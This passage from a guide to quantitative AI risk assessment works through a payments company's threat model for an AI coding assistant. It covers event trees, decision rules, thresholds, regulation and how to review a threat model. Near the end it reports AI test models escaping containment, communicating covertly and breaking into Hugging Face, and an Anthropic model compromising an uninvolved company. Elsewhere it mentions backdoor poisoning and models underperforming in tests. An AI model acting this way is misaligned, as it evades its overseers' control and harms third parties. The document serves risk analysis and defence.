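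A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the risk at about one in 1,000. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve the risk. Having someone outside the team write the tests from the original refund rules would therefore help more than adding another reviewer who shares the team's assumptions.

The workshop report says that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. The number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten, so analysts can't examine them all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that estimates based on the same evidence can share its errors. If AI models perform below their true ability in tests, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low.

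### Harms missing from the total

The tree for the refund chain covers accidental flaws that outsiders exploit. It leaves out dishonest employees, stolen passwords and rounding errors that slowly accumulate. The company could draw a tree for each and add up the results, but the total would still leave out anything nobody had thought of.

If the figures in the trees are right, the total is a lower bound because it leaves out any missing scenarios. But an exaggerated flaw rate could outweigh several missing scenarios and make the total too high. Participants in the workshop thought many current methods produce lower bounds in practice. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough.

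Analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability for causes they have not listed. In its paper, SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity but acknowledges that it matters. If the payments company set it at 0.1% a year, the extra risk in the first calculation would rise from about 0.2% to 0.3%.

The company's records can help it choose a figure. If 6 of its last 20 near misses followed routes missing from its trees, the trees probably miss many ordinary failures too. They may miss an even larger share of severe failures, which are more likely to involve unusual combinations of events.

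The estimated loss can also be too low. The tree stops at $50 million, but a fraud that lasted long enough to cost that much could cost $80 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling extreme losses separately, because its own ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate extreme losses.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A vendor might present a careful analysis that puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The buyer also needs to allow for the chance that it isn't:

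P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vendor's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The second term of the formula is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The first term adds only about one in a billion. The buyer should therefore put the risk at about 10 in a million, which is 10,000 times the vendor's figure.

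If the vendor had claimed a risk of one in a million instead, the buyer's estimate would be about 11 in a million. This thousandfold change in the vendor's claim changes the buyer's estimate by only a tenth. Below a certain point, a lower figure from the same argument barely affects the estimate.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and many companies keep their risk estimates in spreadsheets. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important. In the refund chain, someone might misplace a decimal point (a calculation error) or assume that the payment cap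 covers every kind of refund (a model error).

Nearly any correction to an estimate of one in a billion would raise it, because there is almost no room below it. For ordinary estimates, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Allowing for flaws has a much smaller effect on the refund chain. If its tree had a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 1% a year, the estimate would rise only from about 0.2% to 0.28%.

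No argument is ever certain, but adding a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The vendor's risk then falls from about 10 in a million to about 0.1 in a million. Two arguments based on the same tests would not reduce the risk this much.

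*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to court cases about dangerous experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody could be confident enough in an argument to justify a number that small.

### Several simple models

A more detailed model helps with these errors up to a point, because "Will a reviewer miss this flaw?" is easier to answer than "Will we lose $50 million?" But each new step needs another estimate, and experts may picture different events when they answer. Many workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

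The workshop report finds more support for comparing several models. The company can have more confidence in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and can look for errors where they disagree.

The payments company already has two estimates. Its tree implies a risk of about 0.48% a year from the 9.5 flaws that get past review without the assistant. In the invented example used earlier, the records of other payments companies suggested a risk of between 0.015% and 0.05% for losses from any software flaw. The tree's figure is roughly 10 to 30 times as high.

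One likely reason is that CrowdStrike counted many kinds of vulnerable code, most of which would not let a criminal take money. If only one flaw in ten could be used for theft, the tree's figure would fall to 0.048%, within the range from the records. The extra risk from the assistant would fall to about 0.02% a year, and the expected loss would fall from $102,500 to $10,250. Adding more steps to the tree would not have corrected the mistake if it had still started from the same flaw rate.

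The two models could also support the same decision even if their risk estimates differ. If both showed that extending the payment cap would reduce the risk more than adding a second reviewer, the company could choose between these measures without knowing which estimate was more accurate. The shared result would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same guess about how well the cap works.

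### The case against using numbers

The company's estimate of the expected loss rose from about $10,000 to $1.1 million when it changed a few defensible assumptions. Both figures are based on guesses, though either would look more scientific than that in a board paper. A manager could present the lower figure to justify keeping the assistant or the higher one to justify removing it.

Nobody can check the estimate in the usual way, by comparing it with a record of outcomes. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of floods, but a company that expects one catastrophic loss in 500 years will not see enough such losses to learn whether it was right. The workshop report acknowledges that nobody can show a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes. Sensitivity tests can show that the model's conclusions are stable, but not that they are correct.

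Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative modelling, accept that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. One alternative is to use broad bands of likelihood and severity, as the British government does in its National Risk Register. Bands avoid false precision, but they don't settle the disagreement. If each band covered a factor of ten, the company's estimates would still fall into three different bands.

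*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the main reply to the case against numbers. People who face a choice cannot avoid relying on rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also an option. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the launch. A company that refuses to estimate a risk will still adopt or reject the assistant, and its assumptions about likelihood will be harder to challenge.

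This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to trust the total. The payments company's estimate was most useful for showing that review mattered more than the assistant's code and that the borrowed flaw rate was probably too high. It would be much weaker evidence that the risk of a ruinous loss is acceptably low.

Other industries manage their worst outcomes with firm requirements as well as probability estimates. Touzet and colleagues found this in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. The payments company already has a firm requirement that the assistant never hold credentials for the live payment system. The company should keep that rule whether the estimate is 0.02% or 2%.

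## Deciding what to do about a rare severe harm

The payments company now has to act on estimates that it only partly trusts. Suppose a security firm offers to review every security-sensitive change, separately from the company's own reviewers, for $60,000 a year, and this would halve the risk of the $50 million loss. Whether the company should pay depends on both the estimates and its decision rule. It could compare expected losses, put severity first, set a limit on probability, or guard against the worst case.

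### Expected loss

Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity. On the company's first estimate, the assistant adds an expected loss of $102,500 a year. The review would halve that loss, saving $51,250, but it costs $60,000. On the second estimate, in which reviewers trust the assistant too much and miss 20% of its extra flaws, the expected loss is $410,000. The review would then save $205,000, more than three times its cost.

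To use this rule, the company only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.24% a year. The review breaks even at that point, because half of 0.24% of $50 million is $60,000. The first estimate, 0.205%, was just below it. The average in the company's simulation, which is the right figure for an expected loss, was well above it at about 1%. But if only one flaw in ten would let a thief take money, the savings fall to a tenth and the review doesn't pay for itself under any of these estimates. The most useful next step may therefore be to have a security tester check a sample of flaws and count how many a thief could use.

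These savings come only from catching flaws that the assistant adds, but the outside firm would also catch flaws that people would have written anyway. The company's event tree puts the total risk at 0.68% a year and the expected loss at $340,000, so halving that loss saves $170,000 even on the first estimate. The company should use extra risk to decide whether to adopt the assistant, and total risk to assess a safeguard that covers all its code.

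The best argument for this rule is that it measures a rare fraud and a weekly nuisance on the same scale, in money. An organisation that faces many unrelated risks will also usually lose least over time by following it. The main objection is that the rule treats a 0.2% chance of bankruptcy as equivalent to a certain bill for $102,500. It also depends entirely on the estimate of likelihood, which for rare harms is the least reliable figure the company has.

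### Severity first

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance uses severity and likelihood for separate decisions, whereas expected loss combines them. Priority depends on severity, so a severe harm gets attention however rare it is. Likelihood influences how to respond. Microsoft says people may be able to handle rare but severe failures through escalation and review, while frequent ones need automated controls.

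Multiplying likelihood by severity works for rare failures in a widely used product if the likelihood covers a year instead of a single use. Microsoft argues against multiplying because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users all over the world. Its arithmetic is right, since a billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures, but a yearly likelihood already includes the number of uses. The payments company sends about 2.5 million requests a year, so a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 2.5 times a year. If each fault cost $10,000, the expected loss would be $25,000 a year. A team would go wrong only if it multiplied $10,000 by one in a million, got one cent and didn't multiply that by the number of requests.

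There are two better reasons for putting severity first. The first is that small probability estimates are hard to trust. If an analyst puts the chance of the $50 million loss at one in a million a year, the expected loss is $50 a year, and nobody would spend anything to prevent it. But Ord and colleagues showed that the chance that the analyst's argument is wrong can matter far more than the estimate itself. The second reason is that some losses cannot be undone. The company can repay 1,000 shoppers it charged the wrong fee, but it cannot make published payment histories private again. A calculation in dollars omits this irreversibility unless somebody assigns it a dollar value.

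The rule works best for guarding against a convenient guess, because a manager cannot remove a severe harm from the list by calling it unlikely. However, it cannot rank severe harms against one another. The payments company could not recover from any of the four outcomes on its list, so all four come first. The rule also does not help the company decide whether $60,000 is too much to pay.

Microsoft's advice about the response also needs qualifying, because how fast a harm happens matters as well as how often. Human review suits a rounding error that builds up over months, but a fraud that pays out overnight needs an automatic limit, even if it happens only once a century.

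### Why a coloured matrix can misrank risks

Many organisations prioritise risks using a matrix of likelihood and severity bands, where the colour of each cell shows the priority. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends matrices to AI developers because they make it possible to compare and prioritise risks.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained what can go wrong in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A small example shows the problem. Suppose the bands are as follows:

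| | Under $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 10% a year** | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **1% to 10% a year** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Under 1% a year** | Green | Green | Yellow |

The matrix rates an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million as red and a 0.9% chance of losing $50 million as yellow. It therefore gives priority to the smaller risk, since the expected loss is $121,000 for the first and $450,000 for the second. A 0.01% chance of losing $11 million is also yellow, although its expected loss is $1,100, about 400 times smaller than that of the $50 million risk.

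Cox found that matrices do worst, and can be worse than choosing at random, when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Rare severe harms follow this pattern. Precise bands do not solve the problem, because the example already uses them. The company can still use a matrix to show its board where the risks lie, provided it writes the estimates in the cells and does not set its budget by colour.

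Koessler and Schuett also describe a version that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake. This could suit a harm such as a backdoor, where the company knows little about the probability but can find out how exposed it would be.

### Thresholds

A threshold caps the probability of a defined outcome. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and an operator whose risk falls between them has to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.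 This principle is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

The unit and scope of a limit matter as much as the number. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year and only just met the aviation limit would still average one such failure a century. American rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million covering all three, which left the total about the same. If the payments company set a limit of 0.5% a year for each of ten routes to bankruptcy, it would be accepting a total risk of almost 5% a year.

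The best argument for a threshold is that people choose it before they see the estimate. This makes it harder for a company that wants to keep its assistant to declare afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The main objection is that a threshold needs a reliable estimate but gives people an incentive to produce a low one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests asking different assessors about different steps. At the payments company, the fraud investigator could estimate how often criminals exploit flaws, and someone else could estimate how often the payment cap fails, with neither seeing the total until both had answered.

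The company also can't simply copy a limit from elsewhere, because the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. The paper concludes that a risk threshold should inform major decisions about AI but not determine them until risk estimates improve. For now, it recommends that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Developers can test for these more reliably than they can estimate risk.

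### What laws and AI developers have done

American state laws have so far defined how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. The law gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk has to be. Large developers set and publish their own thresholds, and must comply with them.

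New York came closer to setting a real limit. The original version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 removed this ban and the requirement for an annual independent audit, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer with a strict framework could therefore pay a penalty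 for conduct that a laxer framework would have allowed.

Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for not writing a probability into law yet, but this approach leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

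Developers mostly decide what to do about a rare severe harm based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, sorts models into tiers by capability. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, uses the term "severe harm" only for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A claim that a model is below the threshold for severe harm could therefore mean very different things depending on which framework is used.

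OpenAI says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A buyer such as the payments company could be as cautious about its reviewers, by assuming they miss 20% of flaws until tests with planted flaws show that they miss fewer.

Anthropic's experience shows how a threshold can fail. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company dropped this implied commitment in February 2026, mainly because it feared falling behind less careful competitors. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. The new policy adds regular public reports on overall risk. Williams and Freund think the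 change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept.

The payments company can avoid the same problem by attaching a consequence to its limit that it would accept. If crossing the limit means cancelling the assistant for all 200 developers, managers will look for reasons to deny that the company has crossed it. If it means keeping the assistant out of payment code for a month, they are more likely to follow the rule.

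None of these thresholds protects the payments company directly. Its worst outcome is a loss one-twentieth the size of California's financial threshold, and a rounding error that slowly corrupts thousands of accounts is neither a single incident nor a listed kind of conduct. A vendor's assurance that its model is below the developer's threshold for catastrophic risk is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of refund fraud.

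### Precaution

Under a precautionary rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever its probability. This makes most sense when nobody can estimate the likelihood of the harm, the harm is permanent, and the protection has few drawbacks. The company's rule that the assistant must never hold credentials for the live payment system is a good example, because it has few drawbacks and removes a route to disaster whose probability nobody could reliably estimate.

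Governments sometimes reason this way too. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. The EU's AI Act similarly bans certain uses of AI.

The main objection to the rule is that every option has a worst case. The assistant might contain a backdoor. But if the company refuses it, developers will still write flawed code, they may take longer to fix a flaw during a fraud, and some may paste code into personal accounts outside the company's control. The rule can therefore forbid either using the assistant or refusing it, depending on which disaster the team imagined more vividly. The House chairmen's proposed bans on Chinese models have the same weakness if the replacement model writes less secure code.

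### Far-fetched catastrophes

Imagined disasters are a problem for expected-loss calculations as well as for precaution. Suppose somebody claims that an AI tool has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of causing $1 quadrillion in damage. The expected loss is then $1 million a year. If the company hesitates, the same person can raise the claimed damage to $10 quadrillion, which raises the expected loss to $10 million a year without any new evidence.

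Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a vast reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep this promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

It costs the mugger nothing to name a bigger number. A buyer can therefore ask for things that are harder to invent before it spends money on a particular harm:

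- **A complete mechanism.** Somebody can write out every step from the tool to the loss.
- **Independent evidence for at least one step.** The evidence comes from a test, a record or a study, and not from the person who proposed the harm.
- **A comparison with refusing the tool.** The harm is more likely or more severe with the tool than without it, after counting the risks that refusal would bring.

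The backdoor passes this screen. An outsider publishes poisoned documents, the model learns to leave out a permission check when it sees a certain phrase, a reviewer misses the omission, and the outsider claims refunds. Experiments by Souly and colleagues are evidence that poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, although the ones they planted were simpler. Without the assistant, the outsider would have to bribe a developer or find an existing flaw, which is probably harder. The harm therefore justifies some of the spending on review and on the payment cap, but not an expensive search for the trigger phrase, which would probably miss it.

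Suppose a developer worries that copies of the assistant at thousands of companies will all halt payments on the same day. As written, this worry fails the first test because it is missing a step, not because it sounds strange. The assistant cannot change the payments company's code without approval and has no access to the live system. The developer could supply the missing step by suggesting that the assistant plants dormant flaws over many months and that reviewers approve them. OpenAI's framework includes a similar ability, inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review, in the second of its three tiers for loss of control. If the company's own tests showed that its reviewers missed such flaws, the developer would have evidence for one step.

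The screen can also exclude a real danger that nobody has evidence for yet. The company should therefore keep excluded harms in the document, note what evidence is missing, and use the screen only to decide where to spend money.

### A loss the company could not survive

Expected loss is a useful guide only if good years can make up for bad ones. If the payments company has $30 million in reserves, a $50 million loss would put it out of business, and it would have no later years in which to recover the money.

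The calculation understates such a loss. If the business is worth $150 million, its owners lose all of that when it closes. The expected extra loss on the first estimate is then $307,500 instead of $102,500, and the separate review saves $153,750. These figures still leave out the losses of the shops and shoppers whom the company can no longer pay.

The company can deal with the problem more directly by limiting its chance of closing. Suppose it sets the limit at a total risk of 0.5% a year. The table shows the event tree's results under both assumptions about the company's reviewers.

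| Arrangement | Reviewers miss 5% of flaws | Reviewers trust the assistant and miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.48% | Does not apply |
| Assistant | 0.68% | 2.72% |
| Assistant and separate review | 0.34% | 1.36% |

If the reviewers are careful, the company is over its limit with the assistant alone and under it with the separate review. The company then has to buy the $60,000 review or find something equally effective, even though the first calculation put the cost above the savings. If the reviewers have become too trusting, the separate review is not enough to bring the company within its limit. If only one flaw in ten is useful to a thief, every figure falls to a tenth and the company meets its limit without the review.

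The payment cap limits the size of the loss even if the estimate of likelihood is wrong. If the company capped all refunds at a combined $500,000 a day, a criminal would need 100 days to take $50 million, and the finance team could notice the theft on any of those days. The cap works only if the assistant cannot change it.

The risk that the company might close does not justify unlimited spending on safeguards. A safeguard that cost $5 million a year would use up the company's reserves in six years, so it would be a greater danger than the fraud.

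### Comparing the options

The separate review is one of several options the company has for dealing with the assistant. The table compares five of them by their effect on the four outcomes the company could not recover from.

| Option | $50 million loss | No payments for three days | Records too damaged to show what customers are owed | Payment histories become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Removes the assistant's flaws only if it stays out of payment code | Little effect | Helps if the assistant stays out of the accounting code | Blocks leaks of passwords that the assistant can no longer read |
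| Separate review | Catches more flaws, whoever wrote them | Catches some changes that would break the live system | Catches rounding errors if reviewers test for them | Catches missing permission checks, but not leaked passwords |
| Tested exit plan | Speeds up repairs if the vendor's service fails during a fraud | Shortens an outage for the same reason | Little effect | Helps if the vendor deletes stored code when the contract ends |
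| Delay | Postpones the extra risk | Postpones it | Postpones it | Postpones it |
| Refusal | Removes the extra risk, leaves 0.48% a year | Removes the assistant's part | Removes the assistant's part | Removes it, unless developers use personal accounts |

Narrowing the assistant's access would probably take the least work. Removing passwords from the repository and limiting the assistant to the folders it needs might take a few weeks, and the benefit does not depend on how well the model behaves. Microsoft calls this limiting the "blast radius" and recommends it because nobody can make an AI system behave perfectly.

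A separate review by an outside firm is the most effective measure against the fraud, provided the firm works from the original payment rules rather than the team's own tests.

An exit plan can keep a bad week from becoming a ruinous one, as in the earlier example of the 15-day repair, though it does little to prevent any of the four outcomes. It also makes the other options more realistic, because a company cannot credibly refuse anything if it cannot leave its vendor.

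Delay is worthwhile only if the company uses the time. Suppose the assistant saves $2 million a year in developers' time. Waiting three months gives up $500,000 and, on the first estimate, avoids an expected loss of about $26,000. A two-week delay costs about $77,000, but it lets the company plant flaws and measure how many its reviewers catch before they start using the assistant, a baseline it can't collect later.

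Refusing the assistant gives up the whole $2 million to avoid an expected loss of between about $10,000 and $1.1 million, so expected loss does not justify refusal under any estimate so far. Adopting the assistant with careful reviewers and a separate review is also safer than refusing it without that review. It leaves a 0.34% chance each year of the $50 million loss, compared with 0.48%. Refusing the assistant and buying the review would lower the chance to 0.24%, but the company would give up $2 million a year to reduce the risk by that further 0.1 percentage points.

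On these figures, the company should adopt the assistant for ordinary code now and keep it out of security-sensitive code for the first two weeks, which costs less than delaying everything. During those two weeks, the company can plant the flaws, remove the passwords and extend the cap. It should also pay for the separate review for a year, because the total risk may be above its limit and $60,000 is small compared with losing the business. If its reviewers miss closer to 20% than 5% of the planted flaws, the company should keep the assistant out of payment code for longer.

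The company should refuse the assistant if the vendor insists on credentials for the live payment system. With those credentials, the assistant could move money without review, and the estimates in the table would no longer apply.

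## Checking a threat model and keeping it current

Now that the payments company has finished its threat model, someone independent should review it, not the manager who chose the assistant or a consultant who also works for the vendor. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar separation for AI developers, so that no organisation would sell services to a developer and later audit it. An outside reviewer may know little about the assistant but can still find the most common defects by reading the threat model.

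### Common defects

| Defect | How it looks on the page | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without steps | "AI data breach", followed directly by a rating | The events between the tool and the loss, in order |
| Theft as the only harm | Every entry involves a hacker, a spy or a dishonest employee | Entries for worse output, lawful disclosure, lost service and lost skill |
| A supplier's assurance counted as a safeguard | "The vendor guarantees deletion" | A test of the claim, or a note that it is an untested assumption |
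| One safeguard counted twice | "Code review" and "senior approval", when the senior developer relies on the reviewer's comments | Evidence that one can work when the other has failed |
| "Unlikely" on its own | A word or colour with no period, amount of use or evidence | A range, the period it covers and where it came from |
| No comparison | The risk with the tool, but not without it | The risk under a named alternative |
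| No owner | "IT", or a blank | A named person who can change something, and a date |

Double counting is the hardest of these to notice, because the two safeguards usually have different names and may belong to different departments. The judge can ask what single mistake would defeat both. If there is one, such as the reviewer misreading the refund rules, the two count as one safeguard.

An assurance can have some value. For example, a contract that makes the vendor pay compensation reduces the company's loss, but it doesn't help a customer whose payment history is already public.

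### One bad entry, corrected

The entry below contains all seven defects. The details in the corrected version are invented.

| Line | As written | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI data breach | Customers' payment histories become public |
| Steps | (blank) | A developer leaves a database password in the repository; the assistant sends it to the vendor; somebody reads the vendor's logs, logs in to the database and publishes the histories |
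| Source | Hackers | An intruder or employee at the vendor or one of its suppliers. Lawful disclosure of the logs has a separate entry, because it leads to a different loss |
| Likelihood | Unlikely | 0.1% to 1% over the next 12 months, with 200 developers using the assistant. A scan found 12 working passwords; three experts estimated the later steps |
| Severity | High | Up to 400,000 customers affected; nobody can undo it |
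| Safeguards | Vendor guarantees deletion; code review; senior approval | A weekly scan for passwords; a database that refuses log-ins from outside the company's network, which a tester checks every quarter |
| Assumptions | (blank) | The vendor deletes code after 30 days unless a court orders otherwise. Source: the contract. Not tested |
| Compared with | (blank) | No assistant: the vendor holds no code, but staff could still leak a password |
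| Owner | IT | The head of database security, who changes the 12 passwords by Friday |

The corrected entry looks more alarming, but the company can act on it. Changing 12 passwords removes the known openings for the first step, whatever the vendor does. The entry no longer lists code review because the company's reviewers were not looking for passwords. If they started to, the company could add it back as one safeguard.

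A thoroughly filled-in entry can still be wrong, so the judge should pick a few lines and ask to see the evidence for them, such as the results of last week's scan.

### When the predicted event has not happened

In the company's event tree, the total risk of a $50 million loss is 0.68% a year. The company has no record of such losses to compare with this estimate, so the judge has to use partial checks.

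One check is to vary each input and see whether the decision changes. The $60,000 separate review breaks even at a total risk of 0.24% a year. Any single input could therefore fall to about 35% of its current value before the decision changed. The table compares these break-even points with the lowest values the company considers plausible.

| Input | Estimate | Review stops paying below | Lowest plausible value | Could the decision change? |
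|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes a year | 272 | 96 | 136 | No |
| Flaws that reviewers miss | 5% | 1.8% | 1.25% | Yes |
| Flaws that criminals exploit within a year | 0.5% | 0.18% | 0.05% | Yes |
| Exploits that cost $50 million | 10% | 3.5% | 3.3% | Only just |

A better count of flawed changes would not affect this decision, but a better estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss could. Changing one input at a time can also hide a problem, because halving either the miss rate or the exploitation rate leaves the decision unchanged, but halving both reverses it. And nobody can vary an input that the tree leaves out, such as the share of flaws a thief could use.

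Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the figures. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which average each input's contribution to the result over every order in which the inputs could be added. A stable ranking shows only that the model is coherent.

Another check is to test single steps. Some AI developers already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking challenge with a model's help, to measure how much the model helps. To test its worry that reviewers trust the assistant too much, the payments company could give 40 reviewers ten flawed changes each, with half the changes labelled at random as the assistant's work and half as a colleague's. If reviewers missed the flaws in 40 of the 200 changes labelled as the assistant's and 10 of the 200 labelled as a colleague's, the worry would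 be well founded.

The company should write down its prediction before running the trial. If it expected reviewers to miss 5% of flaws and they miss 12%, the company has a better figure for that step and a reason to be less confident in its other guesses.

Past incidents are a weak check on the tree's estimates. The tree implies that, without the assistant, 9.5 flaws a year get past review and criminals exploit 0.5% of them. That comes to about 0.24 exploited flaws over five years, so if the tree is right, the company had a 79% chance of a clean record. If the true exploitation rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 98%, so a clean record hardly distinguishes between the two rates.

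The number of flaws is more informative. If the tree is right, about 48 flaws got past review in those five years. If later tests of the live code have found only three, either the tree's figure is much too high or most of the flaws are still there. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce, which would make comparisons with the past harder.

The judge can also check whether different models rank the safeguards in the same order. Suppose the event tree shows that extending the payment cap would cut the annual risk by 0.5 percentage points, a separate review by 0.34 and a training course by 0.05. A model based on other companies' losses gives 0.025, 0.017 and 0.0025. The figures differ by a factor of 20, but the order is the same, and Jackson and colleagues think agreement on the order may matter more for a decision than absolute accuracy.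 The company can use the order to decide what to buy first, but not whether to buy it, since on the second model's figures the $60,000 review would save only $8,500 a year.

Jackson and colleagues accept that none of these checks proves the estimate right, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. They aim for the lower standard of giving people enough information to make a reasonable decision under uncertainty.

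### What should reopen the document

The workshop's participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that updates should be made in response to new evidence, not only on a fixed schedule. If a company reviews its threat model only in January, an assumption that fails in February could go uncorrected for eleven months.

Threat models need updating partly because suppliers change between reviews, as shown by Cursor's new pricing and the update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. KESQ's *AI vendors can change their risk profile between reviews* (2026) adds in its headline that most oversight programmes never notice. The article reached KESQ, a Californian broadcaster, through a content distributor and appears to come from Vanta, which sells compliance software and would benefit if buyers believed this. The claim about most programmes therefore needs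 better evidence.

| What changed | How the company would find out | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor's notice, or a shift in the company's weekly test results | Every figure that came from testing the old version |
| Access or tools | The company's own record of permissions | Every entry that relies on the assistant being unable to do something |
| Terms or owner | Contract notices and business news | Entries on stored data, dependence and government pressure |
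| A relevant incident elsewhere | The vendor, the press or a trade association | Entries that share a step with the incident |
| A failed assumption | Tests, court orders or reports from staff | Every entry that cites the assumption |

New access is easy to overlook because the company grants it itself, so no supplier sends a notice. A developer tired of approving small changes might let the assistant approve its own changes to documentation, and a badly written rule might extend this to payment code. This would break an assumption behind all the estimates, which is that a person approves every change.

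Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with its evidence and the team's confidence in it. If a court orders the vendor to keep its logs, the company can search for the assumption "deletes code after 30 days" and reopen only the entries that depend on it. The company still needs a yearly review because some assumptions fail without anyone noticing.

### The Hugging Face breach

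In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without any person directing them to, the models got online, communicated without authorisation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

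Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with public models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

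OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its models' involvement on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI had earlier reasons to recheck its assumptions. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the problems it found and resumed the tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

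If OpenAI had kept a list of its assumptions, "the models cannot reach the internet" would have been near the top. That assumption failed in May, but the list would have helped only if the team that saw the failure had known who was responsible for the assumption.

Few threat models would have listed another company's safety test as a source of harm. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, had no quarrel with it and stood to gain nothing from the attack, so a team that asked "Who would want to attack us?" would have had no reason to think of OpenAI.

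A case at Anthropic would have been even harder to foresee. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that published harmful code during what it had been told was a simulation. An automatic scanner at an uninvolved security company ran the code, and the model then got into that company's systems. The model had not known the company existed when it published the code.

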